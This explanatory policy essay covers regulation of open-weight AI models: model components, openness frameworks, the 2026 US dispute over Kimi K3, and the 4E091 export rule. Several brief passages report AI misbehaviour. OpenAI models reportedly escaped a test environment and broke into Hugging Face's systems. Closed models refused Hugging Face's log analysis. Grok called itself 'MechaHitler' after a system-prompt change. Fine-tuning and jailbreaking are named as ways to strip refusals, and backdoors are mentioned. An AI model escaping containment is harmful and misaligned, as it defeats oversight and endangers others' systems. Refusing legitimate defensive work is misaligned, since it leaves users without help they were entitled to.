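# Regulating Open-Weight AI Models: Weights Alone, or Papers, Evaluations and Code Too

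## Weights, releases and the dispute over regulating them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training that determine the model's outputs. Anyone can download the weights and run or change the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. By September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), and some officials in Washington wanted to restrict them.

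Developers usually publish a paper, test results and code along with a model's weights. A government that wants to regulate open-weight models therefore has to decide whether its rule covers only the weights or these other materials too. The decision affects whether the rule can work and whether it would survive a free-speech challenge in court.

### How training makes weights, and what a copy allows

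A language model is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are the weights. Before training they are random, so the output is gibberish. The training code takes a stretch of text, hides the next word and has the model compute a probability for every word that might come next. The less probability the model gave to the word that really came next, the larger the error. Calculus gives the slope of the error for each weight, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight went up, and the code moves every weight a small step downhill:

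new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

It then repeats this with more text, through trillions of words. (Models actually work with word fragments called tokens.) In later rounds, developers make the same kind of adjustment using sample conversations and graded answers, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Once training ends, nobody needs the data or the training code to use the model, because whatever it learned from them is in the weights.

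A model's weights are large but otherwise ordinary computer data. *Kimi K3*, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card. Moonshot AI split them into 96 numbered files of about 17 gigabytes each. The whole repository is about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, and would fit on an ordinary external drive.

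To run a model, a user needs inference code, which loads the weights and computes outputs from inputs, and enough memory to hold the weights. Kimi K3 needs a powerful server, and Dell lists one built on Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Other models are small enough for a personal device, as Hedlin notes. Either way, the user needs no account with the developer. A licence may set terms of use, but the developer cannot see what happens on someone else's machine.

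Altering a model is usually far cheaper than making one. In fine-tuning, a user resumes training from the published weights with a small set of new examples. A hospital might do this to teach a model the hospital's terminology, while someone else might do it to remove the model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on open-weight AI, lists fine-tuning and jailbreaking (writing prompts that get round a model's refusals) among the risks, as ways to bypass built-in safeguards. The download does not include the filters and monitoring that a company runs around a hosted model.

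The developer also cannot take a release back. A company can switch off a model it hosts, as Anthropic did worldwide in June 2026 when the Commerce Department required an export licence for two of its models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But it cannot switch off downloaded copies. If the developer deletes the repository, those copies still work, and anyone who has one can post it again from another country. So a rule on weights can do much more before the upload than after it.

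### One repository and one law

Suppose a developer posts a model's weights and code in one online repository, along with a technical report that describes the model's design, training and results, and a model card (a structured document that states its intended uses, limits and test results). If a law then forbids releasing the weights, which of these must the developer remove?

A law restricting open-weight models would have to cover the weight files, and whether it should cover anything else depends on its purpose. If the aim is to keep people from running a model, removing the weights is enough, at least for people who have not already downloaded them, because the technical report and inference code cannot be used to run the model without them. If the aim is to keep rivals from building an equally capable model, the report and training code also matter, because they could save a competent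 team a good deal of trial and error, though the team would still need chips and data. There is reason to keep the model card available, publicly or at least on file, because it contains the developer's account of what the model can do and what testers found, which a regulator would want when enforcing the law.

Developers do not always release weights separately from code and documentation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) defines the licensed "software" to include the weights, configuration files, inference and training code, and associated documentation. A legislature that borrowed this definition could unintentionally regulate the paper too. Yet Moonshot also withheld a lot. The chipmaker Nvidia, which offers the model on its site, lists the size of K3's training data and the way Moonshot collected it as undisclosed.

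### The legal vocabulary

Most of the legal argument is American and starts from the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech.

A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops expression before publication, rather than penalising it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional and require the government to justify them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls the classification of AI research a "classic" prior restraint and limits on open model release an "administrative" one.

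Strict scrutiny is the hardest test courts apply to laws that burden speech, and they use it mostly for laws that single out speech for its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and usually loses.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech incidentally while regulating something else. Such a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. The legal scholar Salib cites loudspeakers as an example of a tool for speech that the government may regulate under less stringent review. The test for a rule on weights would depend partly on whether weights are speech, which Vagle (2026) calls unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

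Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to publish information or hand it over. Free-speech law also limits such duties, because the freedom to speak includes some freedom to stay silent. Courts tend to be more lenient toward requirements to state plain facts about a product, as on a food label. A requirement to publish a model card would raise the question of how far these limits apply.

Export licensing requires a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles licensing for most commercial items, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. The controls generally do not cover software or technology that is already published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on further distribution.

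### The American dispute of summer 2026

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July. The model came close to the best American closed models on several benchmarks and cost much less to use, and it revived an argument inside the Trump administration. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had looked at several ways of restricting Chinese models the year before:

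- The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using the labs' technology.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
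- Commerce circulated draft rules based on its powers over domestic supply chains.

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these, but by July some of those colleagues had left. "Ban" here referred to measures aimed at American companies' dealings with Chinese labs and models. As Axios describes them, none would have ordered a developer to take weights offline. The Entity List looks like an awkward tool even for restricting those dealings. Axios's source expected a listing to cut off American access, but ComplexDiscovery points out that a listing mainly affects what Americans send to the listed company, whereas a download is something they receive.

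The administration soon shifted its complaint to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. In remarks quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation and objected only to the covert, industrial kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot had already denied the charge. ComplexDiscovery also cites several researchers who doubted that Fable had been public long enough before K3 was completed for Moonshot to distill it on that scale.

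The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models. They argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They concede the central objection, that a developer loses control of weights once they are released and that altered copies are hard to track down or undo. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to address unlawful extraction from closed models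 with targeted measures that don't restrict distillation itself.

The letter is almost entirely about weights. The signatories do not ask developers to publish papers, model cards or training code, even though their safety argument relies on outsiders being able to examine and benchmark a model. They come closest when they request public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks.

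Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's signature was a little surprising, because only days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 organisations as signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic. Commercial interest partly explains these positions, since Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models and Anthropic sells access to models that it alone controls. But OpenAI and Google signed even though they also mostly sell closed models.

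Anthropic set out its position on 27 July in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei writes that the company has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's, whether or not their weights are public. A secondary fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. Amodei says open weights may well increase these secondary risks, because guardrails are hard to apply and the weights "cannot be withdrawn", but sees no use in forbidding American businesses to run such models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. Amodei instead proposes keeping powerful chips and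 chipmaking equipment out of China and a crackdown on companies that distill American models on a large scale. Developers would also have to test any model above a certain level of capability for safety before they released it, whether or not they planned to publish its weights.

Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and their best examples come from different fields, cybersecurity and biology. That same month, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the task, Axios reported, so the company used open models that it could run itself. In Amodei's example, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence takes years. Both could be right, in which case no single verdict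 on openness would hold in both fields.

Mike Masnick replied two days later in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), whose headline continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." He argues that testing would catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, so a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warns that mandatory testing can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

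The distillation argument is too hasty, and I think most readers of both texts would agree. Amodei defends the crackdown mainly as a way to hold back an authoritarian rival, and safety testing would not do that.

Masnick's readers may well disagree, and they could point to a gap in Amodei's argument. Amodei says distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them, while the danger described in the statement is a rival that pulls ahead. On the cost of testing, Amodei speaks well of proposals that would exempt less capable models from startups and academia. These exemptions would spare small developers, but not a lab releasing open weights near the frontier.

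Amodei does not say what happens when a model fails testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making market access conditional on passing. For an open-weight model, that could mean the developer cannot release the weights until the model passes, so a testing requirement might work as a licence to publish even though its supporters oppose bans.

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas argued for restrictions in a letter of 29 July to the Commerce Secretary (Cotton, 2026). He warned that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors and that auditing gives only limited assurance, and he asked for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. He also called for an open American ecosystem to rival China's, so even he objects more to where the models come from than to the publication of weights.

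The federal government has mostly not restricted open weights since then. The White House's framework for voluntary pre-release review, settled in early August, expressly leaves released open models unrestricted, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In mid-October Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no Entity List action over distillation, though bills to keep Chinese models out of federal procurement were before Congress. Lobbying has continued, and on 2 December Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported a new appeal to lawmakers, this time from the Business Software Alliance.

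## What is published alongside the weights

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 uses the single term "software" for the weights, code and documentation. A rule that treats them differently needs finer categories. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed list in *The Model Openness Framework*, which divides a model release into 17 components. They wrote it to counter "openwashing", the practice of calling a model open source when the developer has published little more than its weights. A legislator could also use it to decide what a rule should cover.

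### Seventeen components in three classes

White and colleagues arrange the components in three classes. Class III (Open Model) is the minimum. Class II (Open Tooling) adds the code and tests, and Class I (Open Science) adds the training data and a full research paper. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, turned the scheme into formal requirements in *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024).

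The table below lists the components. Its last column shows whether each one mainly helps a recipient run the model, modify it, recreate it from scratch, or judge its abilities and behaviour. The specification instead describes what each class as a whole lets people do.

| Class | Component | What it contains | Mainly helps to |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Model architecture | Code for the network's layout | Run, modify |
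| III | Final weights | The numbers at the end of training | Run, modify, judge |
| III | Technical report | An account of the model's performance and use | Judge |
| III | Evaluation results | Test scores and raw outputs | Judge |
| III | Model card | Intended uses, limits and test results | Judge |
| III | Data card | A summary of the training data | Judge |
| III | Sample outputs (optional) | Examples of what the model produces | Judge |
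| II | Training, validation and testing code | The program and settings that produce the weights | Recreate |
| II | Inference code | The program that runs the model | Run |
| II | Evaluation code | Scripts that run the tests | Judge |
| II | Evaluation data | The test items | Judge |
| II | Supporting libraries and tools | Tokenizer, data loaders and similar programs | Run, recreate |
| I | Research paper | A detailed account of methods and results | Recreate, judge |
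| I | Datasets | The data used in training and testing | Recreate, judge |
| I | Data preprocessing code | Programs that clean and format the data | Recreate |
| I | Intermediate weights | Snapshots taken during training, with log files | Recreate, judge |
| I | Model metadata (optional) | Version numbers, lineage and tags | Recreate |

A release earns a class only if it is complete, meaning the developer has published every required component, and open, meaning each component has a licence that allows anyone to use, study, change and share it for any purpose. White and colleagues would call GPT-J, an older language model, open because it has a standard open-source licence, but not BLOOM, whose licence restricts how people may use it. They make an exception for training data, which developers may supply under any licence or none.

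The framework also sorts components into code, data and documentation, and it puts weights under data. Developers usually attach an open-source software licence to their weights, but White and colleagues point out that most such licences don't mention data or the right to modify and redistribute it. They worry that a developer could wait until a model was popular and then demand royalties. They call this an untested grey area. The specification prefers data licences for weights but still accepts software licences. By 2025 the project had launched Open MDW, a licence written for AI models, according to a later version of *The Model Openness Framework*.

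White and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the architecture and the weights in separate files, each with its own licence. Separate files would also suit a regulator, because a developer could take down the weights and leave everything else in place. Courts need not follow the framework when deciding how the law classifies weights.

### Components that nobody can download

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 article in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, take apart the whole AI system and not just the release. They find eight components:

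- compute, meaning the chips and electricity
- data
- source code
- model weights
- system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator adds to whatever the user types
- operational controls and records, from content filters to technical reports
- the application layer, such as a chat window or a connection to a search engine
- the human layer, meaning the people who do the work

What people can do with a repository depends partly on chips and engineers, which it cannot contain. Nobel and colleagues observe that a model that runs only on a few proprietary chip clusters remains constrained by them even when its weights are public. White and colleagues' list does not cover this constraint.

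White and colleagues are much more precise about documentation, though. Nobel and colleagues put model cards, data cards and technical reports in the same component as safety filters and usage logs, and have no separate component for evaluations. White and colleagues list the report, model card, data card and research paper separately, with three more entries for evaluation results, code and data. Their list would be more useful to anyone drafting a rule that restricts weights but protects papers.

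The two groups also disagree about the value of openness. White and colleagues want developers to publish everything. Nobel and colleagues argue that openness is useful only as a means to other goals, and that opening one component can serve one goal while harming another. Publishing weights, for example, lets more people build on a model but makes a dangerous model impossible to recall.

Researchers also disagree about whether openness comes in degrees. White and colleagues count a component as open only if it has an open licence, while Nobel and colleagues place each component on a spectrum. Weights, for example, can be secret, available to selected institutes, public with restrictions or public on permissive terms. Llama 3.1's weights are public with restrictions, since anyone can download them but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate licence from Meta. The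 spectrum suits regulation better, because a government might want to let vetted researchers have weights that it would not want on a public website.

System prompts are useful to publish alongside the weights, because they can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In July 2025 xAI used the system prompt to tell its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also write its system prompt, so a test of the weights may not predict how a product built on them will behave.

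### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate one for AI. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, a developer must publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what the Initiative calls "data information".

Data information is a description of the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered the data. It must also list the data available publicly or from third parties and state where to get it.

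*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, does not require the training data itself. It explains that training data is important for studying a model but is not necessarily what practitioners use to modify one. Nobel and colleagues get this wrong in the table at the end of their article, which lists the definition as requiring training data under a permissive licence.

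Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, developers who want to call even just their weights "open source" must also publish the code used to produce them and information about the training data. Most AI that people call open source doesn't meet this definition and is only open-weight.

The definition sets few requirements for testing. A checklist that volunteers drew up for the Open Source Initiative marks each of White and colleagues' components as required or optional. Training and inference code are required, but evaluation results, evaluation data, evaluation code and the model card are all optional. White and colleagues' lowest level nearly reverses this, requiring evaluation results and a model card but not training code.

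These choices fit the Initiative's purpose, which is to protect people's freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. But if a legislature borrowed the definition to give "open source AI" lighter treatment, the law would reward developers for publishing the means to recreate a model, without ensuring that anyone had published a safety test.

### What a user needs to run a model

A weight file contains long lists of numbers but not full instructions for using them. Suppose a toy model has weights 2 and 3 and receives the input 4. If the architecture multiplies by the first weight and then adds the second, the output is 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. If it adds the second weight before multiplying by the first, the output is 2 × (4 + 3) = 14. A language model has far more steps, so the user needs to know how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one computes.

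The user also needs the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments called tokens and gives each a number. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use 201,088 tokens, according to their model card. The model uses each token's number to look up a set of weights. If the text were numbered by another model's tokenizer, the model would look up the wrong weights and produce nonsense.

Inference code puts all this together and performs the calculation. The Open Source Initiative treats it as part of the model, along with the architecture and weights. White and colleagues say that Class III contains everything needed to modify and build on a model, but they do not require inference code or the tokenizer until Class II. A developer could meet every Class III requirement and still leave users with weights they could not easily run.

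The quality of the code affects how much hardware a user needs. OpenAI published several versions of the inference code for gpt-oss. One is for teaching and needs at least four Nvidia H100 chips because OpenAI did not optimise it. Another runs on a single chip, and a third is for Apple's graphics system. So new code can make a model cheaper to run, or let it run on a different kind of chip, long after the developer has released the weights.

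Code can also be released before the weights. Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and made the inference code public, as PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI* recounts. But Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, so nobody else could use the code to run the model. Within two weeks somebody had leaked the weights online. The programmer Georgi Gerganov then wrote separate inference code, llama.cpp, that ran LLaMA on a laptop. Withholding Meta's code would probably have delayed people with the leaked weights only slightly, since Meta's paper described the architecture.

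A user who has the weights, tokenizer and inference code can run the model without the technical report, model card or test results. The report helps run the model only when the code is missing, because a good programmer can write inference code from a full description of the architecture. A rule that removed the code but left the report online would therefore do little to stop someone who already had the weights.

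### Modifying, recreating and judging a model

Someone who can already run a model needs little else from the developer to modify it. White and colleagues' specification lists fine-tuning among the things people can do with a Class III release. Such a release includes no training code, but general-purpose software can do the job. Some changes don't need new data either. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, describes several in its 2024 report on open weights, including quantization, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory; pruning, which removes some of the weights; and merging several models into one.

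White and colleagues also ask for the optimizer state, a record that many training programs keep of how each weight has been changing. A developer can use it to resume the original training from where it stopped, but doesn't need it to start fine-tuning the model.

Training code, datasets and preprocessing code matter most for recreating a model, which means producing new weights from data. Even with all of them, a team can expect only "a similar model", according to the specification. A technical report may leave out much of what a team would need, and White and colleagues do not require it to include enough detail for reproduction.

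Anyone following a published recipe also needs the chips to train the model. According to its model card, the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, or nearly three months on a thousand H100s running without interruption. Most people who could run the finished model could not get that much computing power, but a large company or a government could. It is harder to say how much a published recipe would help those organizations.

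An outsider can judge a model by reading the developer's test results or by running new tests. White and colleagues complain that developers often disclose too little for anyone to reproduce their results, so users have to rely on the developers' claims. Publishing the evaluation code and data partly solves this, because other people can then repeat the same test. White and colleagues' framework therefore requires developers who invent their own benchmarks to publish them in full.

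But repeating a test also requires access to the model, and public weights provide it without anyone's permission. They also let researchers run tests that the developer never thought of or preferred not to publish. A rule that kept weights private would end this access, and no model card could replace it. The government could replace some of it by arranging private access for selected testers. OpenAI, for instance, let the UK's AI Security Institute test its o1 model before release. Independent researchers who weren't selected would still lose access.

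Nobel and colleagues believe accountability also requires the logs and performance records that a system generates in use, because testing before release can reveal only a limited amount. No developer in their survey makes such records public. For open-weight models, publication by the developer would not help much, since the developer has no logs from copies running on other people's machines.

### What developers actually publish

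The table compares four open-weight releases. The entries for gpt-oss are based on OpenAI's documents. The rest come from a survey of leading models by Nobel and colleagues, who searched each developer's website and its GitHub and Hugging Face accounts. They marked a component "private" if they found no relevant records.

| Component | OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek R1 | Meta Llama 4 | Nvidia Nemotron-4 340B |
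|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, permissive licence | Public, permissive licence | Public, restricted licence | Public, permissive licence |
| Architecture | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Inference code | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Training code | Not released | Private | Private | Public, permissive licence |
| Training data | Described in general terms | Private | Private | Partly open |
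| Type of training hardware | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |

All four developers published enough for others to run and modify their models. Only Nvidia also published training code and some of the training data. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. But Moonshot AI also withheld basic details of the training data for Kimi K3, a newer model.

OpenAI says a little more about its data, which its model card describes as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI says it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. These details help in judging the model's safety, but they are nearly useless for rebuilding it because they do not identify the texts.

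These are modest releases by White and colleagues' standards. Llama 4's restricted licence rules it out even for Class III. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that the gpt-oss weights are under Apache 2.0, which is a suitable licence. But Class III also requires a data card, which should explain how the developer collected the data, and a few general sentences probably would not be enough. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, come much closer to Class I because the institute publishes their training data, training code and intermediate weights.

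Companies can also publish documentation without weights. xAI published a model card for Grok 4.1 but kept the weights and code private, and Google published a technical report on Gemini 2.5, a closed model. For the earlier Grok 1, xAI released weights and inference code, but Nobel and colleagues found nothing public about the training data, code or hardware. There is no technical reason why a rule on weights must also cover reports and model cards, or why requiring those documents would force a company to release its weights.

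### Do policymakers confuse "open" with "open-weight"?

Nobel and colleagues criticize most policymakers for treating openness as a single feature of a model, citing the NTIA's 2024 report, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the EU AI Act as examples. The criticism is fairly accurate for the Action Plan but mostly wrong about the other two.

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden asked the NTIA for a report on the benefits, risks and implications of powerful models "for which the model weights are widely available". The report therefore focused on weights. Nobel and colleagues say it focused almost entirely on the risks of releasing them, but it also weighed the benefits and explained that developers can release weights, code, data and documentation separately and with different restrictions. It also noted that the developer of a closed model can be more transparent by publishing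 good documentation.

The NTIA also asked for public comments on whether making other components available would change the risks or benefits of open weights, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. On competition, it warned that weights released without additional components might create only "the perception of more competition", since a few companies would still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. Nobel and colleagues make a similar argument.

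The Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), does not explain the difference between open-source and open-weight models. Under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", it describes both as models that developers make freely available for anyone to download and modify. It does mention that academic researchers often need training data as well as weights. The confusion probably does little harm here, because the plan leaves release decisions to developers and its recommendations are mostly about access to computing power and wider adoption. It could do more harm in a statute that exempted "open-source" developers.

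The EU AI Act does contain exemptions of that kind, and the charge is weakest here. Recital 102, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, calls for the weights and for information on the model's architecture and use. Nobel and colleagues quote it only as "free and open-source licences . . . including the weights", which makes it look as if only the weights mattered.

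The drafters also recognised that an open release may reveal little about training data. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that developers of open models must therefore still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Being open does not by itself earn the exemption for models that pose a systemic risk. Nobel and colleagues are right that a developer can qualify without publishing training code, but that is a choice about how much to require, and nothing suggests the drafters overlooked the difference.

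Nobel and colleagues think the confusion is dangerous because it makes banning open models look like a natural option. Their main example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. They say the bill would have imposed safety obligations that developers of open-weight frontier models could not meet, because nobody can patch or monitor copies that other people have downloaded. But this example does not support their diagnosis very well, because the difficulty comes from the weights themselves. A legislator who understood all 17 components would still have had to decide whether to allow the release of the weights.

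## What rules aimed at weights cover

A legislator who wants to regulate weights but not papers or code must define weights and decide how the law treats modified ones. The most detailed American attempt is an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration. It defined weights tightly, counted the computing used to produce them in a way that could cover distilled models, and exempted every model whose weights were public. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026, but anyone drafting a new one would probably start from its wording.

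### Export classification 4E091

The US Commerce Department keeps a list of items that may need an export licence, and each entry has a code. In January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security added 4E091 through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to D for software. The full entry is "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations.'" A technical note defines parameters as "any value learned during training" and gives weights and biases (constants the model adds during its calculations) as examples.

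The Bureau also quoted an older definition from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which describes weights as "numerical parameter[s] within an AI model" that help determine its outputs. This definition is slightly broader than the rule's, which covers only numbers that training produced and so leaves out settings that engineers choose by hand, such as the number of layers.

Neither definition covers code, a tokenizer or a technical report. The Bureau left those out on purpose, reasoning that rivals can often find a model's architecture and supporting code in public documents or work them out, but cannot use the model without its weights. They also cannot train their own weights without thousands of advanced chips, which the same rule restricted. The Bureau still left people free to use American models over the internet.

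The operations in the threshold are the additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training, and 10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion of them. The Bureau chose this count as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Its technical note shows how to do the sum for a simple network with N weights. Running one piece of training data through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find how each weight affected the error takes another 4N. For D pieces of data, the total is:

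operations = 6 × N × D

A model with 500 billion weights would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those N should be the number of weights used per token. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, but collecting and curating the data do not.

A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied places could mostly use an exception if they met security conditions. Applications for other destinations faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered weights made abroad if the developer had trained them on chips subject to American controls.

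### Public weights, and models built from them

4E091 did not apply to weights that the developer had published. This was partly because export law generally exempts published material. The Bureau also knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. For example, small research groups could use open weights to study safety, and small companies had built good translation tools on them.

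Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to store its weights in a Brazilian data centre, but not to post the same file publicly. The security guidelines for approved data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also exempt the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The rule makes more sense as protection against theft, because the Bureau was trying to stop secret weights from leaking, and that risk disappears once the owner publishes them.

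Public weights also affected the treatment of closed models. A second note exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on a range of common benchmarks. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one available free. The threshold could rise as open models improved, but better algorithms could not lower it. Exporters could rely on government guidance about the threshold or ask the Bureau for a ruling.

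The wording doesn't quite match that explanation, because the note compares models by the number of operations used to train them, not by their abilities. A company that used a very large number of operations to train a mediocre model could have needed a licence for it, even though a better model was free to download.

If a company downloads published weights, trains them further and keeps the result private, the regulation exempts the new weights unless the extra training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the number in the second note, whichever is higher. In the introduction to the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, which is probably why law firms' summaries of the rule disagree. The introduction only explains the rule, so the figure that counted was 2.5 × 10²⁵. It also fits better because it is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶.

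The table shows what the difference would have meant, assuming that the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that matching it would take the same number, and that a company trains the published model further and keeps the new weights private.

| Extra training | Total | Under the regulation | Using the introduction's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No licence (total below 10²⁶) | No licence |
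| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 11.4 × 10²⁵ | No licence | Licence |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 12 × 10²⁵ | Licence | Licence |

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing than any of the amounts in these rows. The Bureau wanted to leave it unregulated and require a licence only when a company used an open model as the starting point for a much more powerful private one. Even that company could have avoided the licence by publishing the new model. Modified versions of closed models got no such allowance. If the original model was over the threshold, they were too, because further training adds to the total.

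The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which nonetheless remained in the regulations. After the GAO, Congress's audit office, issued a decision on the announcement, the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to assess their exposure, since the government has five years to bring an export case.

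The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended that uncertainty by formally rescinding the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the Bureau removed the 4E091 entry itself, effective 19 November 2026, and kept only a few provisions, which deal with chips. The export list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights, although Commerce had shown in June that it could demand a licence for particular models anyway, when it issued the directive to Anthropic that Khawam describes.

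### "Widely available" weights and California's derivatives

The NTIA's 2024 report was specifically about public weights, which 4E091 left out. Executive Order 14110, which commissioned the report, explained "widely available" only by example, such as weights posted on the internet. When it requested public comments in early 2024, the NTIA asked whether wide availability should depend on how many people or organisations have a copy, and suggested 10,000 or a million as possible cut-offs.

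A numerical cut-off would be hard to apply. A threshold of 10,000 entities might not have covered the first LLaMA weights until after they leaked, when it was too late to act. If the test is public posting, a developer at least knows on the day of release whether the rule applies. The NTIA's July 2024 report recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, so the government never had to enforce either test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

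The order also limited the study to models with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that could pose serious security risks. Parameter count is a poor guide to capability, though the limit seemed reasonable in 2023. Developers have since made small models much better, partly by distilling large ones.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went furthest in following a model after release. It would at first have covered a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It then defined a "covered model derivative", which could be any of these:

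- an unmodified copy of the model
- a copy changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. Otherwise, the original developer would have kept those duties, including taking reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

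This cut-off is close to the one in 4E091, but it would have had nearly the opposite effect on open models. The Bureau considered small modifications too minor to regulate, while California's legislators considered them minor enough that the original developer should still be responsible for the result. A company releasing weights under SB 1047 would have had to consider what strangers might do with a little fine-tuning, which is the realistic danger for an open model.

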